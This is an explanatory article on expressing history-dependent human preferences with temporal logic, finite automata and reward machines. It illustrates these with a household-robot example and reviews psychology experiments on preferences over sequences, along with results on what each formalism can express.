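# Specifying history-dependent human preferences with temporal logics and automata

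## What is a history-dependent preference, and how can a formula or automaton state it?

A history-dependent preference is a preference about how a result comes about, not just about the result. For example, a defendant may care that the court heard both sides before it ruled, whatever the ruling. People can write such preferences in a form that a machine can check, using the exact languages computer scientists have for describing sequences of events. Two common ones are linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and finite automata, which are simple machines that read a sequence one step at a time. Linear temporal logic entered computer science in the 1970s as a way to verify programs. Since the 1990s, AI researchers have used it and its relatives to set tasks for planners and learning agents.

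A history, or trace, is the sequence of states or events an agent produces, as opposed to the state it ends in. A household robot is carrying tea to someone working in a study. In one history, it knocks, walks in and sets the tea on the desk. In another, it does the same without knocking. Both histories end with the same cup on the desk and the robot standing beside it, but most people would prefer the first.

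### Why a reward on the latest step falls short

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a, s′) gives each step a number. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k and the discount factor γ is at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual reward is also Markovian, because it depends only on the current state, action and next state.

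Suppose the state records where the robot is and where the tea is. The knock changes neither, so the robot is in the same state before and after the knock. Walking through the door is then the same step (s, a, s′) in both histories, and r must assign it the same number.

A designer might try paying for the knock itself. That does separate the two totals. But if knocking at the door is worth more than going in, it is worth more again a second later, because the robot is still in the same state, and the best plan is to stand in the corridor knocking forever. If it is worth less, the best plan skips it. Barring an exact tie, no payment produces one knock followed by one entry. (General proofs of what Markovian rewards cannot express take more machinery than this.)

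Adding memory to the state solves this problem. One extra bit, recording whether the robot has knocked, makes walking in unannounced a different step from walking in after a knock, so r can penalize only the first. Whether a preference is history-dependent therefore depends on how the state is described. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same point in *LTL and Beyond* about a robot that should open a freezer door, take something out and close the door again. They note that whether a Markovian reward can capture this task depends on how much information the state holds.

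The general version of the problem comes from 1996 research on planning under uncertainty. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee, but only if somebody had asked for it. They defined a decision process with non-Markovian reward, in which the reward function takes the whole history ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ as its input. They attached rewards to a finite set of logical formulas about the past, because nobody can list a reward for each of infinitely many histories. They also gave an algorithm that works out which facts about the past to add to the state.

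People can do this by hand, but Bacchus and colleagues thought it took "considerable cleverness" to keep the enlarged state small. Sometimes this is impossible. For example, rewarding an agent whenever some fact P held exactly n steps ago requires the state to record whether P held at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations.

### From states to yes-or-no facts

The smallest parts of a temporal formula are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a moment, such as "the plate is on the table", rather than coordinates or pixels. A labelling function L takes what is happening in the environment and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true. In the simplest version, L depends only on the current state. Camacho and colleagues let it depend on the whole step (s, a, s′), so that labels can also describe events. The robot at the study door needs this version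 because a knock doesn't change the state.

As the agent acts, the labelling function turns its run into a sequence of sets of labels. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a robot whose trip from its charger begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. Its sequences start a new entry whenever a label changes, while other researchers read the labels at fixed intervals. This choice changes what "next" means. One of the tutorial's formulas requires the robot to be in the meeting room at the entry right after any entry that contains "kitchen". That is sensible when each entry marks a change, but with one entry per second, the robot would have to leave the kitchen within a second of arriving.

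Most work in the area assumes that the labels are right. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that engineers normally have to build the labelling function by hand for each environment. Their method instead gets labels from a vision-language model that looks at images. It treats these labels as noisy, because one wrong label can put the record of the task in the wrong state.

### Linear temporal logic

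A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single history. The logic's use in computer science goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), where Pnueli wanted to prove properties of programs such as operating systems. An operating system isn't supposed to finish, so whether every request eventually gets a response is a better test of it than whether it halts with the right answer. Pnueli used only two operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always", and wrote this kind of requirement as G(p → F q), which means that whenever p is true, q is true at that moment or later. He left aside some harder cases, such as fairness in a queue, where a user who asks first should get the resource first.

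Today's LTL also has "next" and "until". To state exactly when a formula is true, write the history as an infinite sequence of label sets σ₀σ₁σ₂…, and let i be a position in it. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) work as usual, and a proposition is true at i if it belongs to σᵢ. The temporal operators, as Tumova and colleagues define them, work like this:

- X φ (next) is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
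- φ U ψ (until) is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
- F φ (eventually) is true at i if φ is true at some j ≥ i. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ (always) is true at i if φ is true at every j ≥ i. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A fifth operator, weak until, is useful for rules about procedure. φ W ψ is short for "φ U ψ, or G φ", so φ must hold until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

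In these definitions, the present is part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to become true eventually, but it doesn't require φ to be true at that moment.

The definitions above assume a history that never ends, which suits an operating system better than a task that finishes, such as laying a table. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study LTLf, the variant for histories that end. Its formulas are written the same way, but two truth conditions change. X φ is true only if there is a next position, and the position j in the clause for "until" can't come after the last position.

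This small change gives some formulas a completely different meaning. On an endless history, G F φ means that φ keeps coming back forever, and roboticists use it for patrols. On a history that ends, it means only that φ is true at the last position, so "keep checking the stove" becomes "be checking the stove when you finish". The meaning of the conditional form G(ψ → F φ) changes much less, since it requires every ψ to have a φ at the same position or later, before the history ends.

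### Three wishes for a household robot

Give the robot six propositions. *Plate* and *bowl* are true while that dish is on the table. *Knock*, *enter*, *promise* and *deliver* are true at a step in which the robot knocks on the study door, walks into the study, promises tea or hands the tea over. Its owner has three wishes:

- Order: no bowl before the plate. ¬bowl U plate
- Process: do not enter before knocking. ¬enter W knock
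- Commitment: whatever the robot promises, it delivers. G(promise → F deliver)

The first wish uses the strong "until" because the owner wants the table laid, so the robot fails if the plate never arrives. The second uses the weak "until" because nobody minds if the robot never enters the study.

Here is a short history, read as a finite one.

| Step | What happens | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
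| 0 | The robot is in the kitchen and the table is bare | none |
| 1 | Over the intercom, it promises tea to the person in the study | promise |
| 2 | It puts the plate on the table | plate |
| 3 | It puts the bowl beside the plate | plate, bowl |
| 4 | It walks into the study | plate, bowl, enter |
| 5 | It hands over the tea | plate, bowl, deliver |

The formula for the order wish is true here. *Plate* is first true at step 2, and *bowl* is false at steps 0 and 1, so ¬bowl holds at every step before then. The bowl at step 3 doesn't affect the result because it comes after the plate.

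The formula for the process wish is true if either ¬enter U knock or G ¬enter is true. ¬enter U knock requires a knock at some step, and there is none. G ¬enter requires the robot to stay out of the study, but it enters at step 4. Both parts are false, so the formula is false.

The commitment wish is a conditional that has to hold at every step. At five of the six steps, *promise* is false, so the conditional is automatically true. At step 1, *promise* is true and *deliver* is true later, at step 5, so the conditional holds there too and the formula is true.

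With a knock between steps 3 and 4, the history satisfies all three wishes. If the battery instead dies after step 3, the order wish is still true, and the process wish becomes true because the robot never entered. The commitment wish is false because the history ended before the promised tea came. If the history were read as endless, no wish would have been violated by step 3, since the tea might still come at step 1,000.

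A robot can satisfy a formula without doing what its owner wants. For example, ¬enter W knock is true of a robot that knocks once on Monday morning and then walks in unannounced for the rest of the week, but the owner almost certainly meant a fresh knock for every visit. In an environment with some randomness, researchers measure success by the probability that a policy produces a history satisfying the formula, which Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call the satisfaction probability in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. This measure has the same limitation, since the robot that knocks only on Monday has a satisfaction probability of 1.

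### The order wish as a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that determines the next memory state from the current one and the latest label. Some memory states count as accepting. The automaton accepts a history if it is in an accepting state when the history ends.

For ¬bowl U plate, three memory states are enough: *waiting*, *done* and *failed*. The automaton starts in *waiting* and stays there as long as each label contains neither *plate* nor *bowl*. From *waiting*, it moves to *done* if the latest label contains *plate*, with or without *bowl*, and to *failed* if the label contains *bowl* without *plate*. It never leaves *done* or *failed*, and only *done* is accepting. On the history in the table, the automaton is in *waiting* for steps 0 and 1 and moves to *done* at step 2.

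The automaton for the process wish has the same shape, with *knock* leading to *done* and *enter* without *knock* leading to *failed*. The only real difference is that *waiting* is now accepting too. On finite histories, "until" and "weak until" therefore differ only in whether they accept a history that ends with the robot still waiting.

The commitment wish needs two memory states, *clear* and *owing*. A promise without a delivery at the same step moves the automaton from *clear* to *owing*, and a delivery moves it back. Only *clear* is accepting. Unlike *done* and *failed*, neither state is permanent, so the beginning of a history never settles whether the wish is satisfied. For the other two wishes, it often does. Camacho and colleagues use the standard terms "bad prefix" for a beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the wish and "good prefix" for one that satisfies it whatever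 the continuation. For the order wish, a history that begins with a bowl on a table that has never held a plate has a bad prefix.

Software can translate any LTLf formula into an automaton, though in the worst case the translation takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### From automaton to reward machine

An automaton sorts histories into acceptable and unacceptable, but a learning agent needs numerical rewards. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. They reasoned that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little point in hiding its structure from the agent. In their opening example, delivering coffee to an office, the agent can see from the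 machine's two memory states that the job has two stages, getting the coffee and then bringing it.

Two years later, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave a tidier definition. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states U, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a transition function δᵤ and a state-reward function δᵣ. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ gives a number that depends on the current memory state and the latest label. In the general kind, δᵣ gives each memory state its own reward function over (s, a, s′), so the penalty for using energy could be larger in one stage of a task than in another. An ordinary Markovian reward is a reward machine with a single memory state.

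The order automaton can be converted by assigning a reward to each transition. The common method, which *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) also uses, gives 1 to a transition that completes the task and 0 to all others. Here the transition from *waiting* to *done* gets 1. Making *done* and *failed* terminal ensures that this reward is given only once.

The formula does not fully determine the rewards. Under the common recipe, a robot that puts the bowl down first gets 0, and so does a robot that never lays the table. An owner who minds the first more could assign −1 to the move from *waiting* to *failed*. Discounting also gives the robot a reason to hurry, which is not part of ¬bowl U plate. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 if it is two steps away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away. Bacchus and colleagues had already noticed that "reward the agent for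 achieving G" might mean rewarding it at every step where G holds, only the first time, or at most once every k steps, and that these choices encourage different behaviour.

The order wish depends only mildly on history, because the dishes stay in view. If the state records what is on the table, a Markovian penalty for putting down a bowl where there is no plate would nearly capture the wish. The penalty is wrong only if someone clears the plate away before the bowl arrives, since it still applies even though the formula permits the bowl.

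The study door is the case that needs a reward machine. The machine gives a penalty of 1 for walking in while the memory state is *waiting* and no penalty once it is *done*, so the same step through the door can receive different rewards. The memory state supplies the extra bit of information that the Markovian reward lacked. If the agent chooses its actions using both the environment state s and the memory state u, the reward is Markovian again over the pairs (s, u). This combined model is the product MDP.

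A runtime monitor runs the same automaton alongside the robot and updates the memory state as each label arrives. It raises an alarm when the run reaches *failed* or, if it controls the robot, blocks the action that would lead there. It gives no rewards, and its verdict on the order wish is "undecided" while the run is in *waiting*.

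## Do people's preferences really depend on history?

Somebody has to design each memory state, and the agent has to learn what to do in it, so memory states are worth adding only if people's preferences depend on history. Economists and psychologists have mostly tested this by comparing people's choices with a simple formula for the value of a sequence, V = Σ wₜu(xₜ), where u(xₜ) is how good the outcome in period t is on its own and wₜ is how much that period counts. Discounting is the special case wₜ = γᵗ. Markovian rewards add up in the same way, so if people's choices fitted the formula, an agent could satisfy their preferences without remembering anything, except perhaps the date.

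### Dinners, aunts and headaches

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of the 82 who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two months. But when they would also get the Greek dinner on the other date, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first. At least 37% must have given both answers, and no set of weights on the two dates allows that, because the first answer means that the earlier date counts more and the second means that the later one does.

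A designer could capture a taste for saving the best until last without memory, by adding a clock to the state and making later periods count more. Loewenstein and Prelec found another result that is harder to explain this way. They asked 51 museum visitors in Chicago to plan five Saturday nights, with one French dinner and the rest at home, and 88% chose to have the French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When the researchers added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday of both plans, 51% preferred to have the French dinner on the first. In any weighted sum, the lobster adds the same amount to both plans, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them, but adding it made at least 39% of the visitors switch.

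Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people like sequences that improve but also like to spread good things out. They model this as

Value = Σ uₜ + β Σ dₜ + σ Σ |dₜ|,

where dₜ is how far the total enjoyment up to period t falls short of an even share. A positive β rewards improvement, and a negative σ penalizes bunching. Take three weekends and score a night at home 0, French 1 and lobster 2. With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2, the sequence (1, 0, 0) is worth 0.70 and (0, 1, 0) is worth 0.87, so the French dinner should wait. With lobster at the end, (1, 0, 2) is worth 2.9 and (0, 1, 2) is worth 2.8, so it should come first.

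This model needs a lot of memory because the even share depends on the average over the whole sequence. That average isn't known until the end, so the model has to store the running total from every period. This is easy for three weekends, but a finite automaton can't do it if the sequence can go on forever. A cruder rule, such as "no two fancy dinners less than three weeks apart", needs only four memory states: one for when a dinner is allowed, two for the weeks of waiting and one for failure.

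Preferences also depend on the gap between events. When 48 museum visitors had to schedule a weekend with an unpleasant aunt and a weekend with friends, 90% put the aunt first if the weekends were consecutive, but only 52% did if they were 26 weeks apart. A formula that specifies only the order of the weekends can't distinguish these two cases.

Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, found that the preference for sequences that improve over time largely disappears when researchers ask about it differently. They described three days of tasks to Princeton students: an electric shock with a blood test, holding a hand in ice water, and counting words. Of those who chose between orders, 73% wanted the shock first and the counting last. Other students named the smallest payment they would accept to do the tasks in one of the orders, and the order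 did not affect the amount. In another experiment, 100 people awaiting jury duty spread 30 films, massages or headaches over eight years. About half of the schedules were even, and the rest were split almost equally between improving and declining.

So the wish to spread things out holds up better than the wish for a rising trend. Frederick and Loewenstein think that each method brings different motives to mind, and that putting two sequences side by side draws attention to their trends. This is a concern for training agents on human feedback, which researchers often collect by showing people two histories and asking which is better.

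### Peaks and endings

In the best-known experiment on history and preference, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. When the researchers ran the experiment again without asking for ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one.

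The students had been turning a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. Among the 11 who felt little or no relief, only five did. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, the idea that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and mostly ignore its length.

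An automaton needs only a little memory to apply this rule, because it just has to store the highest rating so far and the latest one. The latest rating can never exceed the highest, so ten rating levels give 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 possible pairs, plus a start state. The dial's 15 levels would give 120 pairs.

In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged another person's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The peak-end score is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one. A reward machine that rewards the agent for lowering this score would therefore give +2 for adding five more minutes of discomfort, whereas a Markovian reward that subtracts the discomfort of each moment would give −4.

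The correlation behind the peak-end rule is well established, but its interpretation is less certain. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later judgements. Duration had almost no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well. Researchers have reproduced the apparent effect of endings in other experiments but traced it to other causes, which suggests that a moment doesn't count for more just because it comes last.

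The two rules differ greatly for an automaton, because no finite automaton can keep an exact average over a history of unlimited length. After k ratings of 10, it takes k ratings of 0 to bring the average down to 5, so the automaton would need a separate state for every k.

### Procedures and promises

The examples of the dinners and the cold water concern how good each moment feels, while those of the knock and the promised tea concern what somebody did. The evidence for the second kind of preference comes from different experiments.

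In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had an experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. An automaton needs five memory states to track these histories: nothing has happened yet, the student has spoken but the experimenter hasn't decided, the student spoke before the decision, the student spoke after it, and the experimenter decided without the student speaking. A single formula can't rank the last three because it can only be true or false.

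The standard experiment on promises is a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cooperate at some cost or keep more money. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg let the second player send a message first. Many promised to cooperate, and both trust and cooperation rose. Their explanation was that people feel guilty about disappointing someone who is counting on them.

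*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether a promise matters apart from the expectations it creates, by swapping some of the partners after players had exchanged messages. Only the player about to decide knew of the swap. Players cooperated more often with the person they had promised than with a new partner who had received the same promise from somebody else, although both partners expected cooperation. So the promise itself seemed to matter. *Promises and Expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) then varied the expectations directly and found that they matter too.

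The two explanations lead to different specifications. If only expectations matter, a robot that can't bring the tea could meet the specification by warning the person early. If the promise itself matters, a warning doesn't cancel the robot's obligation to bring the tea. The robot also has to remember whom it promised, which for k people can take 2ᵏ memory states. However, these experiments involve small sums and strangers, and they measure how people treat each other. They are therefore only indirect evidence of what people want from a machine.

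### What reward models gain from memory

Researchers who train agents on human judgements usually assume that the judge adds up a Markovian reward. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) instead models a rater whose view of each step depends on what came before. The rater's hidden state h updates as hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), and the rater scores the history as Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁). This is close to a reward machine, except that h is a pair of numbers that a neural network learns to update, rather than one of a finite set of states.

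They tested it on five simulated tasks. In the first four, an agent seeks a treasure whose value or location depends on something the agent's current position doesn't reveal. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting a history's total score, for a Markovian model and for their best design overall. The errors can be compared only within a row.

| Task | What the reward depends on | Markovian model | Model with memory |
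|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | Where the treasure has moved to | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | Whether the agent has fetched a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | How long the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | How long the craft has been on the pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The Key task needs only two memory states, while the Charger task needs 51 because the charge rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. A program, rather than people, produced all the scores, and Early and colleagues designed the tasks so that history would matter. The results therefore show that a network can learn what a rater remembers when the scores depend on history, but they don't show whether people's preferences do.

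Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) provided the human judgements for *Preference Transformer* themselves, by watching pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and picking the better clip in each pair. Their model lets the reward at each step depend on all the earlier steps in the clip. It also gives each step a weight, so a fall can count for more than the walking around it. Agents trained on the learned rewards averaged 49.4 on four maze tasks, compared with 20.2 for agents trained with a Markovian reward model. The averages were 83.7 and 62.4 on four walking and hopping tasks, and 74.7 and 72.8 on four robot-arm tasks.

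A control experiment in the same paper makes these numbers much weaker evidence that people judge by history. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with labels from a script that only added up a Markovian reward. In the mazes, their model still scored higher, 50.0 to 26.3, so most of its advantage there appears even when the rewards behind the labels don't depend on history. They suggest that access to history helps the network produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

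On the walking and hopping tasks, the two models performed almost equally well with scripted labels, and a clear gap appeared only with human labels. This could mean that people's judgements depend on history. However, most of the gap comes from one of the four datasets, where the Markovian model's results varied widely between runs. The human judges also marked robots down for things the script ignored, such as being about to fall, which can be visible in a single moment.

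The most convincing example of history-dependent preferences is a one-legged robot that learned to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned in the air, and an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn the trick. Later work gives evidence against history dependence in the standard benchmarks. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) got competitive results on them with a simpler method that used neither a transformer nor a history-dependent reward.

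### Preference or mistake?

Even if an agent could learn the peak-end rule perfectly from people's ratings, it is unclear whether it should act on it. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. None of their subjects mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and on average they falsely remembered the longer trial as less cold at its worst. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel instead. In Medical Xpress' *'Happy ending effect' can bias future decisions, say scientists* (2020), the researcher Vestergaard similarly warns that voters who judge a government by its last months may re-elect an incompetent one.

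On the other side, people live with their memories for much longer than 90 seconds, and a patient with a less awful memory of a procedure may be more willing to follow later medical advice. The students had also been through both trials, and we normally trust a choice more when it comes from experience. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to improve the patient's memory, and think there may be no straightforward answer. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that their results pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

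Judgements of whole lives are harder to dismiss as memory errors, because the people making them are given the full story. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that a reversal of fortune after someone's death changes people's judgements of both how good and how happy the life was. Revising how good the life was is defensible, since a person's life's work can succeed or collapse after they die. But revising how happy it was looks like an error, because nothing that happens after a death can change how the person felt.

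A reasonable test is whether people keep a preference once they know exactly what happened. Many of the cold-water choices would probably fail. After comparing the lengths of the two trials, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The preference for a knock passes, because the owner knows the tea arrived safely and still minds that the robot walked in. The amount of memory a preference requires doesn't tell us whether it will pass. The knock requires three memory states and peak-end requires 56, but the rule that Kahneman and colleagues think people should have followed, which is to prefer less total pain, requires no memory.

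## Which preferences over histories can these languages express, and which can they not?

A person may still hold a preference after careful reflection that a given language cannot express. Which preferences a language can express depends partly on what counts as expressing one. An agent's owner may only need it to behave acceptably, or may need the specification to rank every possible behaviour correctly, including the bad ones.

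### Three meanings of "task"

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learning agent using only a Markovian reward: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of histories of some fixed length. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. A reward expresses an ordering if the expected total rewards come out in the same order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all tie for the highest expected total and every other policy gets less.

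The main example has the form of an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. The environment has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. For instance, suppose a robot can help either Ann or Ben in the morning and either of them again in the afternoon, and its owner wants it to help each of them once a day, in either order. If the state records only the time of day, a Markovian reward consists of four numbers: m_A and m_B for helping Ann or Ben in the morning, and a_A and a_B for the afternoon.

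| Morning, afternoon | Total for the day | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | m_A + a_B | yes |
| Ben, Ann | m_B + a_A | yes |
| Ann, Ann | m_A + a_A | no |
| Ben, Ben | m_B + a_B | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to m_A + m_B + a_A + a_B, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones, and if they tie for the highest total, all four policies tie. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies every afternoon reward by the same factor.

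The same sums rule out any ordering of policies that puts the two fair ones on top. A smaller example shows the same limit for orderings of histories. Suppose someone eats out on two evenings and would rather have the same cuisine twice than two different ones. Adding up a reward for each meal cannot express this preference, because preferring French twice to French then Greek requires a higher reward for French food than for Greek, and preferring Greek twice to Greek then French requires the opposite.

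One bit of memory solves the problem with Ann and Ben. A reward machine can store whom the robot helped in the morning and give a reward of 1 in the afternoon if it helps the other person. If the history has one entry per half-day, LTL can express the same preference with the formula G((morning ∧ ann) → X ben) ∧ G((morning ∧ ben) → X ann).

Such cases are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting Markovian rewards could not express some of them. Rewards could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and even if a task can be expressed in each of several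 environments, no single reward may work in all of them.

The results also depend on how much Alice asks for. Suppose the owner accepts anything except helping Ben twice. No reward gives the three acceptable policies equal value without giving the fourth the same value, but a small bonus for helping Ann ranks all three above it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is a single policy, with a fixed action for each state, a Markovian reward can always make it optimal. A reward can therefore express "Ann in the morning, Ben in the afternoon", and the problem comes from wanting a rule that the robot can follow in more than one way.

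### Where LTL and reward machines come apart

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines and LTL. Each specification ranks all the stationary policies in an environment, which are the policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. LTL ranks them by the probability of satisfying the formula, while Markovian rewards and reward machines rank them by expected discounted reward. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, so the objective has to rank the imperfect policies that training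 does find.

By this standard, reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markovian rewards. But LTL and reward machines can each express rankings that the other can't.

LTL has too few grades. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces exactly one history, and a formula is either true or false of it. The satisfaction probability is therefore 1 or 0, so LTL can't put three such policies in a strict order. If one robot brings hot tea, another brings cold tea and a third brings none, a single formula has to treat two of them as equally good. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 separate them easily. (Researchers also use ranked or weighted lists of formulas, which are a different kind of specification.)

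Reward machines are limited in a different way, because a tiny change to a policy can only make a tiny change to its score. Suppose a robot crosses a room repeatedly. On each crossing it rushes with probability ε, and it breaks something whenever it rushes. The formula G ¬break has a satisfaction probability of 1 if ε is 0, and 0 for any other ε, because a robot that keeps taking the risk forever will eventually break something. If a reward machine instead gives a penalty of 1 for the first breakage, the expected penalty is ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this is about 0.09 when ε is one in a thousand and 0.01 when ε is one in ten thousand. The penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as ε does, so the score doesn't sharply separate a policy that never breaks anything from one that almost never does.

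It is unclear whether an owner should prefer the formula or the reward machine. The formula matches the literal meaning of "never", but it ranks a robot that breaks something every day the same as one that breaks something once in a thousand years. Most owners would want the reward machine's ranking of those two robots.

Looking only at stationary policies also leaves out much of what matters for history-dependent preferences. No stationary policy can make the robot at the study door knock exactly once and then go in. Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common learning algorithms produce them. They note that a formalism that can't express something in their comparison still can't express it when policies have memory, but that some of the positive results no longer hold. For example, one of their more powerful formalisms ranks policies by how often they take each step,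 giving later steps less weight. Among stationary policies, it can express everything a reward machine can. Once policies have memory, two policies can have the same weighted counts but take the steps in different orders, and only the reward machine can distinguish them.

### Counting steps and settling debts

We can also compare the languages by which sets of histories each can pick out, ignoring rewards and environments. By this measure, finite automata are more expressive than LTL.

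Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula is true exactly when a proposition p holds at every even position, whatever its value at odd positions. A robot's owner might want to specify this property if the robot must water the plants every second day and may also water them on other days. The formula p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p) is too strict, as Wolper notes, because it requires p to alternate. A robot that waters the plants every day would violate it.

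The proof uses histories in which p is false only at position i, counting from 0. The rule allows this gap at position 5 but not at position 4. Wolper showed that a formula containing n "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these histories with i greater than n. Roughly, each "next" reaches one position further ahead, while "always", "eventually" and "until" don't depend on how many identical positions occur in a row. So any formula has the same truth value on some history that follows the rule and some history that breaks it. The same argument works for rules about every third or every tenth day.

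An automaton needs only three memory states for the watering rule: *must water*, *free day* and *failed*. It alternates between the first two as long as the robot waters the plants when it must. LTL cannot express this alternation because it can only pick out counter-free sets of histories, meaning those for which repeating the same stretch of input never makes the automaton cycle between different memory states. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this characterization for infinite histories, and *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the matching result for finite histories.

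This gap is fairly easy to close in practice. Wolper's example of a repair adds a hidden proposition q that alternates between true and false, so that G(q → p) expresses the rule. If the labelling function already supplies "even day", the owner doesn't need the hidden proposition. Wolper warned that allowing hidden propositions in general makes it enormously hard to check whether a formula can be satisfied. He instead added new operators built from simple grammars, which can express rules like this one without making the check any harder in the worst case.

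A finite automaton can count only up to a maximum set in advance. Suppose a robot must return as many books as it borrows. With no limit on borrowing, an automaton would need a separate memory state for every number of books owed, just as it would to keep an exact average. Toro Icarte and colleagues similarly note that reward machines can't make the reward depend on how many times the agent has reached a state. But if the library lends at most ten books at a time, eleven memory states and a *failed* state are enough.

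*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) removes the maximum by adding a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. Borrowing a book adds a symbol, returning one removes a symbol, and all the books have been returned when the stack is empty. A stack also preserves order. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then leave by retracing its path. Each move on the way in adds a direction to the stack, and each move on the way out has to reverse the direction on top.

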